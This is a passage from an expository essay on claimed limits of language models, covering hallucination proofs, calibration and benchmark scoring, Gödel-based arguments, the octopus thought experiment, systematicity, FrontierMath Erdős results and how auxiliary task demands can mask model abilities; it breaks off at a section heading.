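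Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They conclude that troublesome hallucinations result from the data or the algorithm, not from the limit proved by the diagonal argument. This seems right, though the amount of data needed may be very large. They assume nothing about the structure of the right answers, and if those answers follow no pattern, a model can learn each one only by seeing it.

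A more concrete result concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use his theorem to show that any model which always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could list those in a table with the right answers, check the table first, and ask the model about the rest. That would solve the halting problem, contradicting Turing's theorem.

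No fixed procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues consider this theorem relevant to users who ask a model whether a loop in their code will end. But many loops are easy to judge, and the theorem does not show that a model will get any particular one wrong. The same limit applies to human programmers who follow a fixed procedure, because a computer could follow it too.

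### Answering "I don't know"

A model will sometimes be wrong if it has to answer yes or no about every program, but it could decline to answer. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) raises this objection to the diagonal proof, and also objects that many questions have several right answers. The proof counts "I don't know" as a hallucination when the right answer is "Berlin", although most people don't use the word that way.

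Some questions have no right answer except a refusal. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of generating. Any sentence the model produces is one it can generate, and the paper counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task. But a person given the same task could sensibly reply that it is impossible, and it is hard to see why a model should lose marks for that reply. Suzuki and colleagues treat unprovable statements this way. They accept the answer that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of set theory.

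Kalai and colleagues point out that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could consist of a calculator and a database of questions with their answers, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. This refutes the claim that every computable system must hallucinate, if hallucinating means giving a false answer. The underlying mathematics still limits what a system can know. A program can avoid false answers about whether other programs halt by leaving some cases open, but no program can answer every case correctly.

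Always abstaining would also make a model useless. Bowen Xu imagines telling a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. We would expect it to work out 1 × 2 without being told the answer. A system that goes beyond what it has seen can be wrong, and he thinks in a world without fixed limits it sometimes will be. This is Hume's point about induction, which applies to people as well.

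What a proof rules out also depends on whether the system can choose what to talk about. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a formal model in which an algorithm sees example sentences from an unknown language and has to produce new sentences of that language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that if the possible languages can be put in a list, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. Their result is consistent with the diagonal argument because the algorithm never has to answer a particular question. It can also keep to a small part of the language, and their original algorithm sometimes produced only a vanishing fraction of the correct sentences.

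### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues give a different, statistical explanation of why models state falsehoods, and it concerns the sort of fact people actually ask about. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn and none of the dates were.

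Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues ask how often a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, will be wrong about such facts. They use Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. Turing's method estimates a chance of about 20% that the next bird will belong to a species new to her. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthday the data never mentions. For each of those people, the model has to guess among 365 dates without evidence.

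The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors and that questions come up as often in use as in training. It also assumes that each fact is random and independent of the others. With *s* for the share of training examples that appear only once and *N* for the number of examples, the error rate for birthdays is, with probability at least 99%, no lower than

*s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

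When *s* = 20%, the two middle terms reduce the minimum error rate to about 18% minus δ for 100 million examples and about 8% minus δ for a million. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above *s*, so with enough data the bound is close to the best possible.

The remaining term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, δ compares a model's probabilities with the data, but at a single threshold. A base model usually has a small δ because its training rewards accurate probabilities. If the probabilities above the threshold were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would improve the model's predictions, and training would tend to make that change. This explains why a base model does not say "I don't know" every time. If texts usually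 give a date where a date belongs, a model that matches them will usually give one too. A model that always abstained would make no errors, which the bound allows because δ would be large.

Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Further training before release can make models less calibrated, and in principle it could also teach them to abstain when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for models' continued guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including MuSR, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a developer who wants high scores has a reason to produce a model that guesses.

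"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should say "I don't know", while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2 points. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so a random guess at someone's birthday loses almost a whole point on average.

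Under such a rule, DeepSeek-V3 would do best to answer "I don't know" when asked for Kalai's birthday. It would still not know the date, but a search tool might well supply it. The theorem shows what a model cannot get from its training data, and a fact missing from that data may be easy to find elsewhere.

### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

None of these results gives people an advantage over machines in principle. The best-known attempt to prove such an advantage starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas presented the argument in 1959, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it in two books.

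Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. If a system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), can prove basic arithmetic, and has theorems that a program can list, then there are true statements about whole numbers that it cannot prove. Gödel showed how to construct one. Roughly, this statement is true exactly when the system does not prove it. If the system proved the statement, the statement would be false, and Gödel showed that the system would then be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove the statement, which means the statement is true.

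Lucas next supposes that a human mathematician is a machine. Everything she could ever prove would then be a theorem of some formal system F. But she can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that F's Gödel sentence is true, although F cannot prove it, so she is not F. Since F could have been any system, Lucas concludes that she is not a machine.

Most philosophers and logicians reject the argument, usually because of the step where the mathematician sees that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if F is consistent. F can prove that too, although it cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. To do better than F, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture everything she could ever prove, so it would be extremely complicated, and she might not recognise it as a description of herself even if someone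 showed it to her.

She also has reason to doubt that F is consistent, because mathematicians make mistakes. Gottlob Frege, one of the most careful logicians of the nineteenth century, based arithmetic on axioms that seemed obvious to him until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction. Lucas replies that people reject contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system proves every statement. This shows that people try to be consistent, but Frege tried and failed. A machine could also be programmed to withdraw an axiom when it finds a contradiction.

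Even if Lucas were right about people, his argument would imply little about what a language model can say. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, and a language model that sometimes makes false statements is not restricted to the theorems of any consistent system. It can write that a formal system's Gödel sentence is true and give Gödel's reason for thinking so. Unless it has established that the system is consistent, its claim needs the same qualification as the mathematician's.

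### Whether a system belongs to the class

No test of a trained model can overturn a correct proof, but whether GPT-5 or any other product meets the proof's assumptions is a question of fact. A chatbot that answers at once may fall under the single-pass theorem, while the same model may fall outside it if the developer lets it write ten thousand tokens before answering. If the model has a code interpreter, it can write a short program to search a map of one-way streets and have an ordinary computer run it. The theorem still holds for the network, but it no longer limits the whole system.

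Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, list the main assumptions behind the single-pass limits as finite precision, a constant number of layers and a constant output length. They accept that relaxing any of these extends what a transformer can do. But they cite the 29.2% score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a sign of the intrinsic difficulty of this type of reasoning. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote out long reasoning before it answered, so the single-pass results do not explain its score well, and a much higher score by a later model would not refute any of them.

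It is much harder to build a system outside the class covered by the diagonal argument or the halting theorem. Adding a code interpreter does not help, because a program that calls another program is still a program. Access to outside information makes more of a difference. A system that can read a thermometer or ask a person does not have to compute the answer from its prompt and training alone, but this kind of information does not help it solve the halting problem.

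In general, the wider the class of systems a proof covers, the easier it is to be sure that a product belongs to it, but the less the proof usually shows about questions users would ask. Every chatbot is a computer program, but the proof about all programs shows only that no chatbot can be right about everything. The result about trigram models concerns two particular English sentences, but no current chatbot is a trigram model. The single-pass theorem lies between these two, and is informative about models that meet its assumptions and are given long enough inputs.

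People outside a company often cannot check those assumptions. A developer may not publish how many layers a model has, or may hide the reasoning the model writes before answering. The developer can also add a tool to the harness without changing the product's name. Anyone who applies a theorem to such a product has to find out these details, and check them again when the product changes.

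## Arguments that training or architecture rules knowledge out

A theorem about transformers covers only the systems that meet its assumptions. Some researchers have argued for limits that apply more widely, starting from a general description of how people build or train language models instead of a theorem. If such an argument worked, nobody would need to test a model for the kind of knowledge in question.

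### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the observable part of language, such as ink on paper or characters in a file, and meaning as a relation between forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. If Ann asks Bob to shut the window, her words are form, but her request is about a window. A model trained on text receives only the words, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how they relate to the window.

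Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, the octopus can get away with praising the idea. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it has no way to work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller add that the earlier conversations succeeded only because A read meaning into the replies.

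In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus that has learned language only by intercepting two islanders' messages cannot help one of them use sticks to fend off a bear. This failure may only reflect a lack of relevant text. The islanders may never have discussed bears, whereas a language model trains on a great deal of text about bears, sticks and self-defence. The argument therefore depends on the claim that more text of this kind would still not supply meaning. Bender and Koller limit that claim to systems trained on form alone, and allow that a system also trained on something like pictures might learn some meaning. Many current chatbots process images, so the argument does not directly apply to them.

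### Systematic thought

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as models of the mind. They observed that abilities to think come in groups. For example, anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. They explained this by proposing that thoughts have parts, which stand for Ann, Bob and loving, and that the mind rearranges these parts by rules that depend on the thought's structure.

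Critics of neural networks argue that the networks lack structured symbols. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, present the argument as a dilemma for defenders of networks. If a network lacks such symbols, it will fail to reproduce the systematic character of thought. If it succeeds, it must be implementing a system of symbols and rules, and then the symbols explain the thinking and the network is only the machinery they run on.

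*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2022) compares how a symbolic system and a neural network infer P from "P and Q". The symbolic system takes the formula apart, so it can make the inference however long or unfamiliar P and Q are. Veres thinks the network merely learns a statistical association between the two formulas. He predicts that its inference would fail if P and Q stood for complex formulas that were absent from the training data.

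### Knowledge cut off from behaviour

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) grants that chatbots have knowledge in roughly the sense that a book does. He accepts their factual statements as a record of that knowledge and asks whether they use it. In knowledge-based systems, an older type of AI program, behaviour depends on stored knowledge, so different knowledge would have led to different behaviour. Broersen argues that chatbots' behaviour does not depend on their knowledge in this way.

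His main example is chess. A chatbot can state the rules correctly, including obscure ones, and then make an illegal move. He thinks the statement comes from patterns in texts about the rules and the move comes from patterns in records of games, and that next-token prediction training does not connect the two. To support this, he imagines training a model on chess books that state the rules wrongly but report only legal games. The model would learn both patterns, so it would play legally but explain the rules wrongly.

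Broersen argues that when an ordinary chatbot's moves do fit the rules it states, this is because human authors wrote both kinds of text, and human authors follow the rules they know. More training brings the chatbot's statements and moves closer together, but he claims it never makes one cause the other.

The thought experiment, which Broersen did not run, shows at most that training can produce a disconnected model, not that ordinary training does. In ordinary books, the rules of chess help to predict the moves, so a network that used its knowledge of the rules to choose moves might predict the text better. Finding out whether any network does this requires studying trained networks.

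Broersen also concedes in a footnote that knowledge supplied in a prompt can guide behaviour, though he thinks this creates further disconnects. The concession weakens his claim that what a chatbot reports is never the basis for what it does in the conversation. When a model writes "the bishop cannot jump over the pawn" in its chain of thought, it adds its own knowledge to the text it uses to choose its move.

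One could object that people also fail to act on what they know. Broersen replies that someone who notices such a contradiction will give reasons for it and usually change either the behaviour or the belief. A chatbot, he says, apologises because its developers trained it to, and often makes the same kind of mistake again. But testers can measure how often a model repeats a mistake after a correction, and the rate may differ between models.

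### The Redescription Fallacy

Millière and Buckner think that people debating language models often commit what they call the Redescription Fallacy, which is to argue that a model cannot have some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions. The same reasoning would show that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that brains cannot think because their activity consists of neurons firing.

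To avoid the fallacy, an opponent has to show that no system that fits the low-level description could have the capacity, however its parts were organised. The result about trigram models shows this, because the right ending depends on a word the model never receives. "It only predicts the next word" gives no comparable reason, because predicting the next line of a proof may require working out what follows from the previous lines.

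Bender and Koller add the premise that text does not contain the information needed to connect words with things. This is the right sort of premise, but the octopus story illustrates it without proving it. People write about the world, so the patterns in their text depend partly on what the world is like. A model could learn which cities are near each other from travel writing alone. The premise is easier to defend if meaning also requires contact with the cities, or an intention to communicate about them, but the argument then depends largely on how meaning is defined.

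Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue that networks lack parts that have meanings and affect what the system does next. They do not show that a network cannot acquire such parts in training, and their dilemma allows for networks that implement symbols. Millière and Buckner describe another possibility, in which a network combines meanings systematically using continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is therefore more about how to explain a network's success than about whether it can succeed.

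Broersen also takes as a premise that next-token prediction provides no mechanism to connect knowledge with behaviour, and he supports this with his imagined chess books. That example shows at most that training on those books would not produce the connection, whereas Broersen needs a reason why no training text could produce it.

None of this shows that language models have the capacities in question, since a system that could acquire a capacity may still fail to do so. Millière and Buckner think that a model's architecture, size, training task and training data are often not enough to determine whether it has them, and that researchers also have to study how the trained model behaves and what happens inside it.

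### Recombining known commands

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test of whether networks can recombine what they have learned. It pairs simple commands, such as "jump twice", with the actions that carry them out, such as JUMP JUMP. A network trains on some commands, for example "jump" by itself and "walk twice", and then has to carry out others, such as "jump twice". Other versions require longer sequences of actions than any in training. An artificial language is useful because it is almost impossible to show that a large language model has never seen a particular sentence pattern.

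Early networks did much worse on the new commands than on the ones they had trained on, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected. Millière and Buckner report that many transformers have since reached good or perfect accuracy on SCAN and similar tests. Some researchers changed the architecture, while others added training examples that made the structure of the commands easier to learn.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni had more success with a standard transformer, which had no built-in rules for combining words. They trained it on a stream of different artificial tasks, so that it practised learning new tasks from a few examples. It then generalised systematically in a controlled experiment, with an accuracy and a pattern of errors similar to people's.

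These results refute the claim that a standard network cannot recombine known parts in new ways. They do not show that ordinary training on internet text is enough, because Lake and Baroni designed their training to encourage this ability. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can also say that the successful networks implement symbols. Veres similarly argues that when networks without built-in rules write working code, this does not show that programming has no rules, since programming languages have explicit grammars. Millière and Buckner agree that behaviour alone cannot determine whether a successful network uses symbols or something else.

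### A prediction about addition

Bender and Koller made a more specific prediction in an appendix. They asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers were poor. They argued that no pure language model could solve this problem, because solving it requires interpreting the words as being about numbers.

Almost immediately afterwards, in 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text, got essentially all two-digit additions and about 80% of three-digit additions right when the prompt included some solved examples. OpenAI searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 had probably not memorised most of the answers. It did much worse with longer numbers, but it could clearly answer "three plus five".

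Bender and Koller could reply that GPT-3 gives the right answer without knowing what "three" means. The prediction would still be wrong, because it was about whether a pure language model could solve the problem.

### The Novelty Horizon and open problems

Researchers still make predictions of this kind. In November 2026 Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, proposed a limit on what language models can reliably do. They say that a task is beyond the horizon if it meets any of these conditions:

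- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data. (The convex hull of some points on a page is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.)
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations learned in training do not capture.
- It depends on information that appeared after the training data ends.

They claim that larger models, more data and better prompts cannot get a language model across this horizon, and that only fundamental changes, such as adding a causal model of the world, could.

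Kimuya and colleagues draw their evidence from one electrical experiment, a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage. They had a "GPT-5.2 class model" write programs to generate realistic measurements and compared these with real ones. The real voltage and current measurements each have their own error, so they depart from Ohm's law, typically by about 0.006 ohms. When the model had only basic information about the circuit, its program calculated one quantity from the other, so the discrepancy was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. When the model had the full experimental procedure, all the voltages it generated were below 0.3 volts, where the diodes' effect does not appear.

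This is good evidence that nobody should accept that model's invented data as measurements, but weak evidence of a permanent limit. A program can add separate errors to voltage and current with very little extra code, and nothing about next-token prediction prevents a model from writing that code. Neither the model nor a physicist could have known the exact noise of a sensor they had never used.

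The convex hull is also a doubtful boundary. Kimuya and colleagues do not specify a single space in which to draw the hull. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a new example typically falls outside the hull of even a large dataset, so tasks that models already do well could count as beyond the horizon.

Mathematics provides a harder test of whether models can produce something new. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

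OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 when given one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which cost $218 and took 15 hours. Four other models solved none. Astra brought its total to five in further attempts, often with larger budgets, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI (2026) has since counted 17 of the problems as solved, including any that people solved without AI. The latest published training cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested by 29 October was June, before any of the solutions appeared.

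The checks matter because an earlier claim of this sort was wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom explained that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers he did not know about. Lean removes most doubts about whether a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

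Kimuya and colleagues say that crossing the horizon is essential for novel discovery, and a solution to an open problem is a discovery by most people's standards. If Astra's proofs were beyond the horizon, a language model has crossed it. Kimuya and colleagues could say that Astra only recombined known mathematics, so its proofs were inside the horizon, but then the horizon does not prevent discoveries of this kind. They could also point out that Astra had tools, including a computer algebra system and a collection of papers. In that case their limit may apply to a model on its own, but it is less relevant to the systems scientists use.

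None of this shows that Astra can solve most open problems or predict the readings of an unfamiliar sensor. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no model can produce new mathematics, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) already describes earlier AI results as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics.

### Claims that behaviour can refute

Behaviour can refute the claim that no language model will ever behave as if it knew a particular thing. Bender and Koller's prediction about addition was of this type, and so is Veres's prediction about unfamiliar formulas. Another type of claim is that a language model will not count as knowing something, whatever it does. This is consistent with even perfect behaviour, so behavioural evidence cannot refute it.

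Some arguments move between the two. Broersen cites illegal chess moves and hallucinations as evidence of the disconnect, but also says that the disconnect remains when training has made it invisible. He accepts that he will not persuade a behaviourist, who cares only about what the chatbot does. But if illegal moves are evidence of the disconnect, a long run of legal play must be at least slight evidence against it.

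The argument by Kimuya and colleagues has a similar problem. They say that anyone who claims a future language model has crossed the horizon must show that its design has changed fundamentally, and that better scores on tasks inside the horizon are not enough. That is fair if they identify the tasks beyond the horizon in advance, but if they move a task inside the horizon whenever a model succeeds at it, no success could count as evidence against their claim.

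A claim that no behaviour could refute may still be worth discussing. Broersen's claim is partly about a mechanism, which researchers could look for inside a network. Bender and Koller's depends on what meaning is, which philosophers and linguists can reasonably debate. But a claim compatible with any behaviour gives no reason to expect a chatbot to give bad advice, even to the person facing a bear in Bender and Koller's example.

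### Predicting difficulty from the training task

Facts about training can still help predict which tasks will be difficult for a model. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that a system's abilities reflect the problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds and have to find them months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored food. Language models developed by predicting the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better with common tasks and sentences, even where frequency should make no difference.

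They tested this with ciphers, among other tasks. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, so the same method decodes a shift of 13 and a shift of 12. But people often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, and hardly ever use 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

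The prediction about answers has a mathematical basis. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output accounts for the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. Only one sentence fits a coded message, so the second factor should not matter. But if the model can only roughly identify which sentences fit, several candidates remain, and it will tend to produce a common one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a good next-word predictor should behave somewhat as if it carried out this calculation, not that models actually do so.

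GPT-4's accuracy followed the predicted pattern:

| What varied | Task | More common version | Less common version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The answer | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues expected the input to matter less than the answer, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect of the input in the encoding task. They also checked whether the models failed because language models process pieces of words rather than letters. Both models could spell more than 99% of 1,000 common words, so that is unlikely to be the main reason they failed.

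"Embers of Autoregression" claims only that some things are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. Its experiments could therefore use simple prompts without a search for the best ones, as long as they treated both versions of a task alike. The weaker claim also makes the paper's predictions easier to test than the Novelty Horizon, since they would have been wrong if GPT-4 had decoded rare sentences better than common ones.

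Both models date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. McCoy and colleagues apply their predictions only where a model makes some errors, so a perfect score on these ciphers would not refute them. Testers would then need harder tasks to check the predictions. The analysis also covers only next-word prediction, whereas developers now reward models for correct answers in later training, which could reduce the advantage of common sentences or create new biases. To predict the errors of a current reasoning model, researchers would have to account for those rewards and then test the model again.

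## What a failed test shows

When GPT-4 failed to decode a shift cipher, it may have lacked the ability, or something else about the test may have got in its way. How much a failure shows depends on this ratio:

P(failure | the system lacks the ability) ÷ P(failure | the system has the ability)

By Bayes' rule, a failed test multiplies the odds that a system lacks an ability by the probability that a system without the ability would fail, divided by the probability that a system with it would fail. Suppose that systems without the ability always fail. If one in twenty capable systems would also fail, a failure multiplies the odds by 20. If the test is so badly designed that four in five capable systems would fail, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.25, so the tester learns very little.

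Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers who study language models readily suspect that a model passed a test by a shortcut, but seldom ask whether it failed for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence. They suspect that this assumption comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as people, but they don't think researchers should correct one bias with another.

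### Failing despite competence

Psychologists know many cases in which an animal or person has an ability but fails a test of it. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself may fail because it doesn't mind the mark. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from her other language get in the way.

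Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. One is a demand from the task's format that lowers performance but is independent of the ability the tester wants to measure. A format that is harmless for one system can seriously hinder another. For example, people can easily keep their place in a short list of letters, but GPT-4 often could not.

A model can also fail a test because it does too little computation when answering. A chain of thought gives it more, but extra computation can also change the answer without any written steps. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that repeats an internal calculation a chosen number of times before it produces a word. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. With the same question and weights, the model preferred "jars"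 as the missing word after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

The remaining factor in a failed test is interference between mechanisms inside the network. In some small transformers, for example, memorised sums masked a general method for modular addition.

### Asking for a judgement or reading off probabilities

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took the idea of task demands from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they had learned. Task demands are different from the difficulty of the skill being tested. Larger numbers make a sum harder, but putting the sum into a story about apples means the test also measures reading.

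Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, none of them trained further after learning to predict text. For grammar, the less demanding method was to compare the probabilities a model gave to two sentences, and the more demanding one was to ask the model which sentence was better. They asked each question twice, once with the sentences in each order. A model that guessed would get half the pairs right by either method, so guessing cannot explain a difference between the two results.

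Comparing probabilities had less of an advantage over asking in larger models. The evidence for this effect of size is only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046) but stronger for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005). Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored barely above chance when asked, so someone who had only asked them might have concluded that they could not tell good sentences from bad ones. Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model at ten points in its training, on number puzzles and word prediction. The less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier, so when an ability seems to appear depends partly on the test.

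However, making a test less demanding does not always help. In one of their puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. The larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer even when they only had to choose between the two.

Hu and Levy (2023) concluded in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that failing questions about grammar is not conclusive evidence that a model has missed a rule. They also warned that outside researchers have limited access to the probabilities of commercial models. Testers of those models often have to rely on prompting, the more demanding method.

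### Nested sentences

Comparing probabilities does not remove every auxiliary factor. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested whether four versions of GPT-2 gave the right form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. They used sentences in which one subject and verb come between another subject and its verb, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red".

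Without "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on "holds". With that phrase added, they did worse than chance in one condition, where the man is near something plural. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", they usually preferred "hold". In an earlier experiment in Italian, people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they did better than chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers fall short in processing nested structure.

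Andrew Lampinen noticed that the comparison was uneven, because the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He tested two versions of another model, Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, and put either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. Two examples gave the models less information than the instructions had given the people. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that, with only two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger version beat people on almost every structure.

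Chinchilla is larger than GPT-2, so the change of model may explain part of the improvement. But size cannot explain why both versions of Chinchilla also did significantly better with eight examples than with two. Eight sentences alone are too few to teach anyone how English verbs agree with their subjects, so the examples more likely got the models to apply something they had already learned.

People also make more mistakes as sentences become more deeply nested, and linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than ignorance of grammar. Lappin reports a similar explanation from Oh and Linzen for why models now do better than people at such tasks: a model has access to all the earlier words in its input, while a person has to remember them. In the same way, a model may fail a test because it lacks instructions rather than knowledge. Both explanations require checking, in each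 case, that memory or instructions affect the result.

### The shuffled alphabet

The dispute over analogies is harder to settle. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on several types of analogy problem. In one type, the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m".

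Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing patterns from its training data, so they wrote new problems using a made-up alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this on a larger scale. They moved up to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, and each problem showed the new order. They tested 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The models did much worse with the altered alphabets than with the normal one, while people did about equally well with all of them.

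In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. They argued that problems with a shuffled alphabet require counting positions, and that language models are bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions of letters without being told to. It then did about as well as people, although it still got 50 of 120 problems wrong.

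The pattern of errors supports their explanation. In one set of ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It used code to measure the size of the step in only one problem, which was also the only one it got right.

But the comparison with and without code has a flaw. In the runs without code, Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only its answer. In the runs with code, GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning as well. The improvement could therefore come from better counting, from more computation, or from both. Runs in which GPT-4 reasoned in words but had no code would help to separate these explanations.

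Lewis and Mitchell also have evidence that counting cannot explain all the failures. When they asked the models which letter came just before or after a given one in the new alphabets, the answers were generally right. They also tested puzzles that don't require counting through an alphabet, in which the solver fills a gap in a three-by-three grid of numbers. When the gap was always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 was right 81% of the time. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine cases they checked.

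Lewis and Mitchell asked for brief answers and did not test chains of thought, so GPT-4 may have failed because it had too little computation. That explanation is different from bad counting and needs its own test.

All the models in these disputes are now out of date, and their scores are not evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do. The methods still apply to new models. A researcher can change a condition that should not matter to the ability, or give people and models the same preparation, and see whether the failure goes away.

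### Tests that reject right answers

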